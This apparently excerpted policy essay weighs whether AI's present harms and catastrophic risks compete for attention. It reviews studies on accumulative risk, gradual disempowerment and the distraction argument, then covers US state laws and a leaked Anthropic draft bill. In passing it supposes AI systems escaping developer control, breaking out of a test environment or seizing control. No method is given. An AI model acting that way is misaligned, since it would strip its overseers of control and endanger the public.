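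Much of the argument over 80,000 Hours is about facts. Effective altruists disagree about when AGI will arrive, how dangerous it will be and whether anyone can make it safer. Someone who learned that AGI was 50 years away would have less reason to choose an AI career now, whatever they valued. How industry money affects the movement's judgement is also a factual question, though outsiders will struggle to investigate it.

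New facts about AI won't settle how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a person's, or whether creating a happy life is as good as saving one. Research on animal minds might change some people's views, but two people who agree about what a hen feels can still weigh it differently. Worldview diversification is mainly a way to act despite such disagreements.

Pedersen and Moss found that the effective altruists they surveyed tended to give AI a higher priority if they were comfortable with low-probability, high-impact projects. Two donors might agree that a research grant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a disaster, but only one might be willing to risk achieving nothing. Respondents who prioritised AI were also less willing to defer to mainstream experts, so they disagreed with other respondents about whose evidence to trust.

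People often support the same cause for different reasons, so their choice of charity doesn't show whether they disagree with other donors about facts or about values. A donor who gives to GiveWell because they doubt that alignment research works might switch after a convincing experiment, but one who gives because they feel a stronger duty to people who are dying now probably wouldn't.

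## The view that present harms and catastrophic risks belong together

Some researchers think it is a mistake to treat present harms and catastrophic risks as separate problems, as donors who divide their money among causes and critics who want that money moved usually do. They argue that present harms could build up into a catastrophe or make one more likely, so anyone who wants to prevent extinction has a reason to work on surveillance, disinformation and unemployment.

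### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk comes from one abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions, none of which threatens humanity by itself. Over time they weaken the systems people depend on, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, which results from many individually trivial emissions.

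Her main scenario takes place in 2040. One chain of events in it starts with household appliances.

1. Criminals break into internet-connected fridges and mirrors to steal people's identities. Each break-in looks like an isolated crime.
2. The hijacked devices form AI-run networks that can attack power grids and communications.
3. A cyberattack hits critical power grids on three continents at once and causes huge blackouts.
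4. Financial markets collapse, because AI-driven manipulation had already made them unstable.
5. People riot. Years of deepfakes and disinformation have destroyed their trust in one another, so governments struggle to restore order.
6. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The early links are believable. In 2016 a network of hijacked cameras and home routers made Twitter, Netflix and other sites unreachable for many Americans for several hours. The last link is much harder to establish. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can spread worldwide within weeks, but the world recovered, so it doesn't show that a collapse would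 be permanent.

Long chains are also less likely than they sound. If each of the five steps from one link to the next had a 50 percent chance, the whole chain would have about a 3 percent chance. Other chains could end in the same place, so the total risk might be higher. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate the total, and says that researchers will need new methods to work out how smaller risks combine. She sees no inherent reason to consider accumulative risk less plausible than decisive risk, and she may be right, but that isn't evidence that either is likely.

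Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for central control of advanced AI, like the international system for limiting nuclear weapons. She thinks accumulative risks call for many bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for dangers building up across banks. She wants both approaches, and wants safety researchers to give as much attention to how social harms compound as to how a superintelligence might fail.

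### Present AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, had earlier made the more modest claim that AI can matter for existential risk without itself causing a catastrophe. It can be a risk factor, meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity but could push countries to use nuclear weapons or invent worse ones.

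Social media is an example of how this could happen with AI that already exists. Recommendation systems promote posts that make people angry, because angry people keep scrolling. This helps misinformation spread and erodes trust in government. In a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19, both would lead more people to refuse vaccines or ignore quarantine. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also describe how an AI arms race between countries could raise the chance of nuclear war and lead developers to skip safety precautions, and how AI surveillance could help make a dictatorship permanent.

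In their diagram of these paths, tension between states feeds into five of the six sources of existential risk they consider, while surveillance of citizens feeds into only one. They call conclusions from this comparison speculative because they have no estimates of how strong each connection is.

Critics who put present harms first have reason to be wary of this kind of comparison. It ranks present harms by how much they contribute to a catastrophe, and some of the best-documented ones may contribute almost nothing. Kasirzadeh herself says that not every social risk has existential implications. It is hard to see how the face-analysis programs that misclassified darker-skinned women could lead to the end of civilisation, and making such programs more accurate might even help a government that wanted to track everyone. Discrimination is wrong whether or not it makes extinction more likely.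 People who work on it because it is wrong would gain little by presenting it as a risk factor, and they could lose their case if estimates of the risk changed.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humanity could lose control of its future without a takeover or a dramatic collapse. They start by observing that economies and governments serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and governments need their work. The second reason is easy to miss because no society has ever been able to do without people's work.

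In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Cafés sell coffee because people with wages want it. If AI did nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, they would lose those wages and the influence that comes with them. A company that kept humans in charge would lose business to one that didn't.

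Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe version of the result. In the mild version, people live comfortably on income from shares or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

People would presumably notice and object. But companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Losing influence in one area would make it harder for people to keep it in others. Because this could happen without any AI disobeying anyone, Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. They admit that nobody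 has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

This argument gives people who fear a catastrophe a reason to support measures that many critics already want, so a safety researcher and a trade unionist could support the same law for different reasons. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path, from workers losing their jobs to people being unable to meet basic needs. Much of its proposed remedy is to manage how society adopts AI and make sure people's needs are met.

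Oil states offer a rough test of whether strong institutions can outlast a government's need for its people's work. Many governments that live on oil money, and so depend less on taxes, treat their citizens badly. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. That suggests strong institutions can last, at least for some decades and when neighbouring countries still depend on workers.

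Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe societies sliding towards disaster with little resistance, as each change reinforces the next. In practice people organise, and their resistance could slow, reverse or redirect the process. Jedlička adds that the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause upheaval before it arrives, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

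This is a fair warning against treating the scenarios as forecasts, but it overlooks Kulveit and colleagues' explanation of why resistance might fail. Workers in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries won shorter hours and safer factories partly because employers couldn't run the factories without them. AI could remove that bargaining power. If so, resistance is most likely to work while employers still need people, which is a reason to start early.

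### How separate the two research fields are

Two recent studies found that researchers on present harms and researchers on catastrophic risks rarely work together, though they might be expected to if the two subjects are so closely connected.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then used the keywords to label the papers and their authors by field. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. If the two fields were the same size and people chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50 percent.

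Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the fields fragile. They found that 58.0 percent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers ran through the best-connected 1 percent of authors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 percent of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent under shuffled labels.

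The fields do overlap, however, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had work that matched both sets of keywords. Specialists in most subjects also tend to write with each other, so it is hard to tell whether this gap is unusually wide without a comparison to, say, heart and cancer research.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of 3,555 papers. Of these, 1,775 came from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 were safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, a kind of work that Roytburg and Miller left out. A language model scored nearly all the papers on how directly they engaged with the other field and how far they combined the two fields' ideas. It scored 95.4 percent low on both. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 combined some of the fields' concerns without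 discussing their disagreements, 59 brought the fields together properly, and 32 rejected the other field's approach. Few papers in either field rejected the other's approach, but ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do so.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the 95.4 percent "disengagement" and describe this as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores can't show that it was deliberate. A paper about protecting a model from corrupted data may leave out racial bias simply because it isn't relevant. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers and at first agreed only modestly with the model's scores. They then read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, which made the final agreement look better than an independent check would have.

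They also found that the fields study several of the same problems in different ways.

| Shared problem | Ethics research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Models that nobody understands | Explanations that help people challenge a decision | Studying a model's inner workings to monitor and control it |
| Unreliable tests | Whether a system treats groups fairly | Whether a system is robust or has dangerous abilities |
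| Weak governance | Who is liable for harm | Whether systems are technically reliable |
| Undisclosed training data | Copyright and abusive content | What models memorise and how well they generalise |
| Conditions that change after training | Whether a system stays fair | Whether a system keeps performing well |

The two fields meet most directly over human values. Of the 59 papers that brought them together, about 31 percent dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10 percent of the papers that stayed within one field. None of the 59 dealt with making models robust against attack, while about 20 percent of the single-field papers did. Joint work therefore focuses more on which values AI should serve, and most of the engineering is left to each field separately.

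Only six of the papers that engaged across the fields considered whether systems that are safe individually could be dangerous together. This question is close to the central problem for both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al., so the research that would best test their arguments has hardly begun.

### Institutions and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reach a related position through a different argument. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the transformation will be limited by how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet.

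Kapoor and colleagues contrast this view with two others. The first is that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. Many heads of AI companies expect this, and so do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. The second view belongs to people who know the obstacles well but mainly want to protect existing institutions from disruption. They might answer predictions of rapid cures, for instance, by pointing out that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years, but ask how to make them faster.

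They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Aligning the leading models, or keeping them from people who would misuse them, would then be only a partial defence. They want a broad range of defences and say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a hospital with good backups and a practised paper system can keep treating patients after a cyberattack, whether the attacker was a criminal, a hostile government or an AI that had escaped control.

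Resilience is especially useful against accumulative risk, because it could interrupt the chain of events Kasirzadeh describes at several points. Power grids could isolate a failure before it spread, and exchanges could halt trading before falling prices triggered more selling. Resilience would help much less against a superintelligence that could anticipate each of these defences, so its value partly depends on how likely such a system is to exist and escape control.

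Whether resilience is the most neglected defence depends on what counts as resilience. Governments spend far more on public health, cybersecurity and emergency services than anyone spends on alignment, though little of that money is meant to prepare for advanced AI. The claim is more plausible for preparations specific to AI. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* makes a similar complaint about the institutions that have to adapt to AI. It calls alignment "a two-sided problem", because even a perfectly aligned system could do serious harm in a society that wasn't ready for it.

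### Competition for a fixed budget

Bristow and colleagues found that people on both sides blame competitive pressure and weak accountability for harmful AI, and that they support many of the same policies. That is a good reason to cooperate, but two problems with the same cause can still compete for money. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, and a hospital with money for one new ward still has to choose between them. Only money spent on getting people to stop smoking reduces both diseases. (Public attention may not behave like a fixed budget.)

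Compulsory incident reporting, backed by independent audits, would serve both agendas. A regulator could learn about a model that broke out of its test environment and about a hiring program that rejected older applicants. Companies can hide both kinds of failure more easily when they investigate themselves. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see auditing and incident reporting as an opportunity for joint work that few researchers have taken. Among papers that brought the fields together, 13 of the 38 from safety dealt with public oversight, compared with 1 of the 21 from ethics. Ethics researchers aren't indifferent to oversight, though, since 7 of the 26 ethics papers that rejected the safety field's approach also took it up.

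Other measures serve only one agenda. Changing the American hospital algorithm to predict sickness instead of cost would get more Black patients the care they need, but it would not help control a superintelligence.

A measure that helps with both problems can be worth funding even when a specialised project would do more against either one. Suppose a million dollars spent on incident reporting does three units of good against present harms and three against catastrophic risks, while the same money spent on a specialised project does five units against one problem and none against the other. Two donors have a million dollars each, and one cares about present harms and the other about catastrophic risks. If each funds a specialised project, each problem gets five units. If both fund incident reporting, each problem gets six. The donors do better by cooperating, although each would do better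 still by funding a specialised project while the other paid for the reporting.

If reporting did only two units of good against each problem, cooperation would give each problem four units, and the donors would do better to work separately. Cooperation is better when the shared measure does more than half as much for each problem as a specialised one would. Nobody seems to have measured this for real AI policies, so it remains unclear how much joint work could reduce the competition for money.

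In some cases the two sides want opposite things. A company can publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can run and modify it. Many safety researchers worry that people will misuse such a model and that nobody will be able to recall it, while many ethics researchers worry that keeping models closed leaves a few companies in control. The toxic-language filters that harmed speakers of African American English create a similar conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh set aside goals that may be impossible to reconcile, so their study shows where cooperation is possible but not how much of the dispute it could settle.

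Legislators can often satisfy both sides with a single law on reporting or audits. But a foundation choosing between a team that studies deception in AI models and one that checks hospital software for bias still has to decide which work is worth more.

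## Does talk of extinction crowd out attention to present harms?

Money a foundation spends on one danger can't be spent on another, but a newspaper reader can worry about two dangers at once, and a legislature can pass laws on both. The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms therefore needs evidence that attention to one reduces attention to the other. Buolamwini made a checkable version of the charge in 2023, when she said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts both money and legislators' attention. Gebru goes further and suspects that people who invest heavily in AI use such talk as a deliberate diversion.

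### The argument in steps

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from news articles, interviews and blog posts. According to this argument, discussion of existential risk has four effects.

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate debates about AI policy while they argue for self-regulation.
3. It lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
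4. It leads politicians to focus their bills on AI that doesn't exist yet.

The argument concludes that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI causes today. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect is real, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They find the argument largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which is on the side that critics accuse of distracting people. That is a reason to check their evidence, which is uneven.

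They are most convincing about investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT had just shown millions of people what the technology could do, and its success explains both the investment and the alarm. The alarm may still have had a smaller effect on investment. Ball suggests that it can work as salesmanship, because a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be powerful. Nobody seems to have measured how many investors think that way.

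As for the executives, Swoboda and colleagues reply that rich industries have always had a large say in policy. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of American state governments' reports on AI policy, supports this. It found that industry had disproportionate weight on the committees, which hardly considered slowing or refusing AI. The committees were discussing subjects such as algorithmic bias, so companies didn't need the threat of extinction to get a seat. But Swoboda and colleagues also compare AI executives with those of tobacco and energy companies, who played down the dangers of their products. The heads of the AI companies, by contrast, signed a statement that ranked the danger of AI with that of nuclear war. Either sincere fear or clever marketing could explain this difference.

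Critics have little evidence that companies promote talk of extinction to draw attention away from present harms. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature that produced them offline. That July, whistleblowers told American regulators that OpenAI's staff agreements restricted employees from reporting safety concerns. A company that wanted to promote discussion of future dangers would be unlikely to restrict employees from raising them. But these are only two anecdotes, and executives have often talked about catastrophe since.

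Swoboda and colleagues cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, as evidence about lawmakers. In 2024 he signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Hendrycks helped draft. Newsom has since signed a different law on catastrophic risk, so this evidence needs updating.

Even if all four effects were real, they would distract people only if attention to one danger reduced attention to the other. Swoboda and colleagues accept that this sometimes happens. For instance, rules that make developers remove prejudice and abuse from training data might do nothing about a system that seeks power.

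Their analysis also leaves open whether talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms, because they refute only one argument for that claim. Such talk could draw away young researchers or take up a minister's time without having any of the four effects, and only measurement can show whether it does.

### What alarming headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts ordinary readers from AI's present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

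Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started with real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, or how large its impact would be.

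Participants were more worried about immediate harms than existential ones. In the June experiment, they considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to cause them, even after reading headlines about extinction. The table shows how those headlines changed the average ratings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
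| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four of the P values could have fallen below 0.05 by chance, and they raised the values to allow for this.

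The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the first study, the headlines also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of what would be expected if talk of extinction distracted people from present harms. The evidence for this effect was weaker in the third study.

One result favoured the distraction argument. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The adjusted P value was just above the usual threshold for significance, but that threshold is a convention, so the result deserves to be taken seriously. In Study 3, which repeated the question with more people, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The unadjusted P value for that difference, 0.45, implies that the true effect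 probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A small fall is still possible, but one as large as in Study 2 is unlikely.

Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen harm of each kind, while those in Study 3 were all American and rated every harm on the list. Chance is the simplest explanation for the different results, but another British sample would help confirm it.

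The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about priorities, because someone rating each danger separately can give both the same high score. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings in the first two studies but base their conclusion on the ratings. They also measured the effect of five headlines read once, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

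Other research suggests that extinction has never had much of the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which would move them to act. Messages about jobs and children worked best, and messages about existential risk worked worst in every demographic group. The researchers take the danger of extinction seriously and want the public to demand action on it, so this was probably not the result they hoped for. They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through two years of warnings about extinction and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

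### Why opinion doesn't settle what institutions do

Narayanan distinguishes between distraction that affects what individuals think and distraction that affects the coalitions that lobby for laws. He used to accept the distraction argument, but said publicly in 2025 that he had been wrong about both kinds. In his view, the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, even though they were mostly unwilling to work together.

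Hoes and Gilardi tested only whether talk of extinction crowds out the public's attention to present harms. It could still crowd out policymakers' attention, even if no voter changed their mind. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public ranks an issue low, officials and organised interests largely decide policy. In surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, they found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Ministers who hear about extinction every week from the heads of AI companies could therefore neglect discrimination without the public noticing.

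Institutions also have less room than individuals do to attend to both extinction risk and present harms. A committee can hold only one hearing on a given morning, a government may write one major AI bill in a decade, and a new agency has a limited staff and mandate.

Some researchers study this question by analysing what people say to officials. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that stories about AI risk shape the agendas, funding and rules of public institutions. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examines the hearings on AI that a United States Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and describes how industry's account of the technology served to justify some forms of regulation over others. Such studies are useful evidence of how people try to persuade officials, but they can't show what the officials would have done if nobody had mentioned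 extinction.

Britain provides one of the clearest examples of present harms being displaced. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A well-funded agency thus dropped a present harm from its focus. But the government justified the change on grounds of national security rather than extinction, and other British regulators remained responsible for discrimination.

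### The evidence from 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on Erich Grunewald for evidence about institutions. In late 2023, he gathered five kinds of data on what had happened since the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news that spring. Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and placed himself closer to the safety side, considered none of the five conclusive on its own.

Grunewald first looked at policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as severe risks, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had introduced bills that year on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. Britain's AI Safety Summit was evidence of crowding out, because three of its four round tables on risk concerned subjects related to extinction. Grunewald gave this less weight, since international meetings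 tend to take up global dangers, just as an environmental summit is more likely to discuss climate change than litter.

Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That ended both its measures against bias and its requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. The order is still evidence that officials could deal with both subjects at once. Its revocation shows that a government that wants fewer rules of any kind can set back work on both.

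Grunewald also estimated how Google searches for 14 people, organisations and subjects changed when more people searched for extinction by AI. For ten of the 14, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. He measured the changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the number of searches normally varies. When searches for extinction by AI rose by one standard deviation, searches for Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, rose by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1.

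These estimates allow for general interest in AI but assume that no other hidden cause affected both sets of searches, which Grunewald admitted was unrealistic. Searches for copyright and AI ethics also rose overall after that spring, by at least one standard deviation each, so if talk of extinction drew some attention away from them, other factors more than offset the loss.

The third kind of data was critics' Twitter follower counts. Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan all gained followers faster around the time extinction was in the news, or soon after.

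Data from the critics' own organisations show that their funding from the Ford Foundation rose. Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 (about $114,000 a year) and another $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Its grants to DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations take months to approve grants, so these figures could have missed a slower decline. They also don't show how total spending is split between present harms and extinction risk.

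The last argument is a comparison with environmentalism, where few people complain that attention to climate change distracts from air pollution, even though air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Grunewald didn't find this very persuasive, because hardly anyone who cares about pollution denies climate change, whereas many people who care about biased algorithms doubt that AI could cause extinction.

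He eventually lost interest in whether talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms, because he thought the likelihood of extinction mattered more. If AI may well kill everyone, nobody would call that risk a distraction. If the chance is negligible, it deserves no attention, even if discussing it takes none away from other problems. He is right that the odds matter most, but legislators can't wait for agreement on them, and there is a record of what they have done in the meantime.

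### Which laws passed

The best-known AI law Congress has passed since 2023 covers a present harm. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. The main federal bill on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, was still before Congress in October 2026.

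Most other American AI laws come from the states. In late 2025 Trump warned them not to regulate AI, but six months later ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were increasingly doing so.

Three states have laws aimed at the most powerful models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning think tank AEI, groups their requirements under transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, makes the largest developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois went further in 2026 by requiring independent audits.

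Far more laws and bills address present harms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots alone. California enacted several laws on chatbots and on digital replicas, which imitate a real person's voice or appearance. Its legislature also passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision in mid-September, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The act would bar employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone solely on the output of an automated system, and from using such systems to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then punishing those workers.

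California, New York and Illinois are among the most active states in passing laws about both catastrophe and present harms. If laws about catastrophe crowded out laws about present harms, states with more of the former should have fewer of the latter. This pattern doesn't prove that one kind helps the other, since large states with big legislatures tend to pass more laws of every sort, but it shows little sign of crowding out.

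Some present harms can still be neglected even when many AI laws are passed. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 against discrimination by automated systems, but the state postponed it after businesses objected. It is now due to take effect in January 2027, according to the compliance website AI Law Tracker. In message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, jobs and children were the subjects that moved people most, and children's safety has been a major theme of the new state bills. Discrimination and surveillance may therefore be losing out more to other present harms and business lobbying than to talk of extinction.

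### Whether companies want the rules they ask for

Regulatory capture happens when rules that should protect the public come to serve an industry instead. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is especially prone to it because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Capture can also affect which problems officials take up first. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, and 15 named agenda-setting as a way companies influence regulation. Some feared rules that would overemphasise certain goals at the expense of others.

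Critics describe two ways companies might exploit fear of extinction. Established firms could use it to secure rules that are expensive to follow and so keep smaller rivals out. Or they could use it to look responsible and so avoid binding rules. Companies would support strict laws in the first case and oppose them in the second.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, initially seemed to fit the first theory. In May 2023 he told the Senate subcommittee whose hearings Leach studied that the government should license the most powerful models. But in 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which was much milder than a licensing system, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". In August 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation, started with more than $100 million from backers including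 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI's support for strict rules seems to have faded as actual rules became more likely, which fits the second theory better.

Anthropic has behaved differently. It said that SB 1047, once amended, would probably do more good than harm, and it endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. It is partly true that laws like SB 53 require little change from Anthropic because it already did most of what they mandate, but publishing a safety plan under threat of a fine is a firmer commitment than publishing one voluntarily.

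Meta's leaders have mostly dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, but the company still opposed SB 1047. In 2023 Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, used the distraction argument, warning that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate challenges. Newsom relied on a related argument when he vetoed the bill, saying that a law about the largest models would overlook smaller, specialised ones that might be just as dangerous. A company can therefore fight a safety law without talking about extinction, and can find the distraction argument convenient for doing so.

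The industry's trade groups object to both AI safety laws and laws on present harms. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) summarises the complaints of an association whose members include Google and Meta. The association says that broad definitions, heavy compliance requirements and wide liability in state bills could harm businesses and innovation, and its complaints cover bills on chatbots and digital replicas as well as AI safety. If companies saw safety laws as a harmless substitute for laws on present harms, we might expect their lobbyists to welcome safety laws.

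This opposition is good evidence against the theory that big companies promote fear of extinction to get strict rules. It doesn't refute Ball's point about salesmanship, because a company can benefit from the publicity that fear brings while opposing the resulting laws.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) sets out the bill's terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal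 court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

Outside evaluators would check the companies' models and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. A company could pay its own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

Anthropic's draft AI bill infuriated people who want strong safety laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, finds it weaker in two main ways than the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July.

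The evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. In court, the judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. The Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as safe, so tightening the rules would take another act of Congress. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape.

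Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unimpressed, because lawmakers treat a bill they receive from a company as the company's request.

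The episode is good evidence for the ordinary claim of regulatory capture, since a company tried to write its industry's rules in its own favour. But the draft is poor evidence that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which address catastrophic risk through public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. A company that used fear of catastrophe to escape rules on present harms would want the opposite.

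Critics can reasonably answer that sparing civil-rights laws is a small concession from Anthropic, because those laws mostly bind the employers, landlords and hospitals that use AI rather than the companies that make it. Under the draft, a model also could not be blocked for discrimination, however extensive. This would matter most if Congress passed the bill and then moved on, believing it had dealt with AI. Hashim similarly fears that a weak safety law now would prevent a stronger one later. A bill that did little about present harms or catastrophic risks could therefore keep Congress from addressing either.

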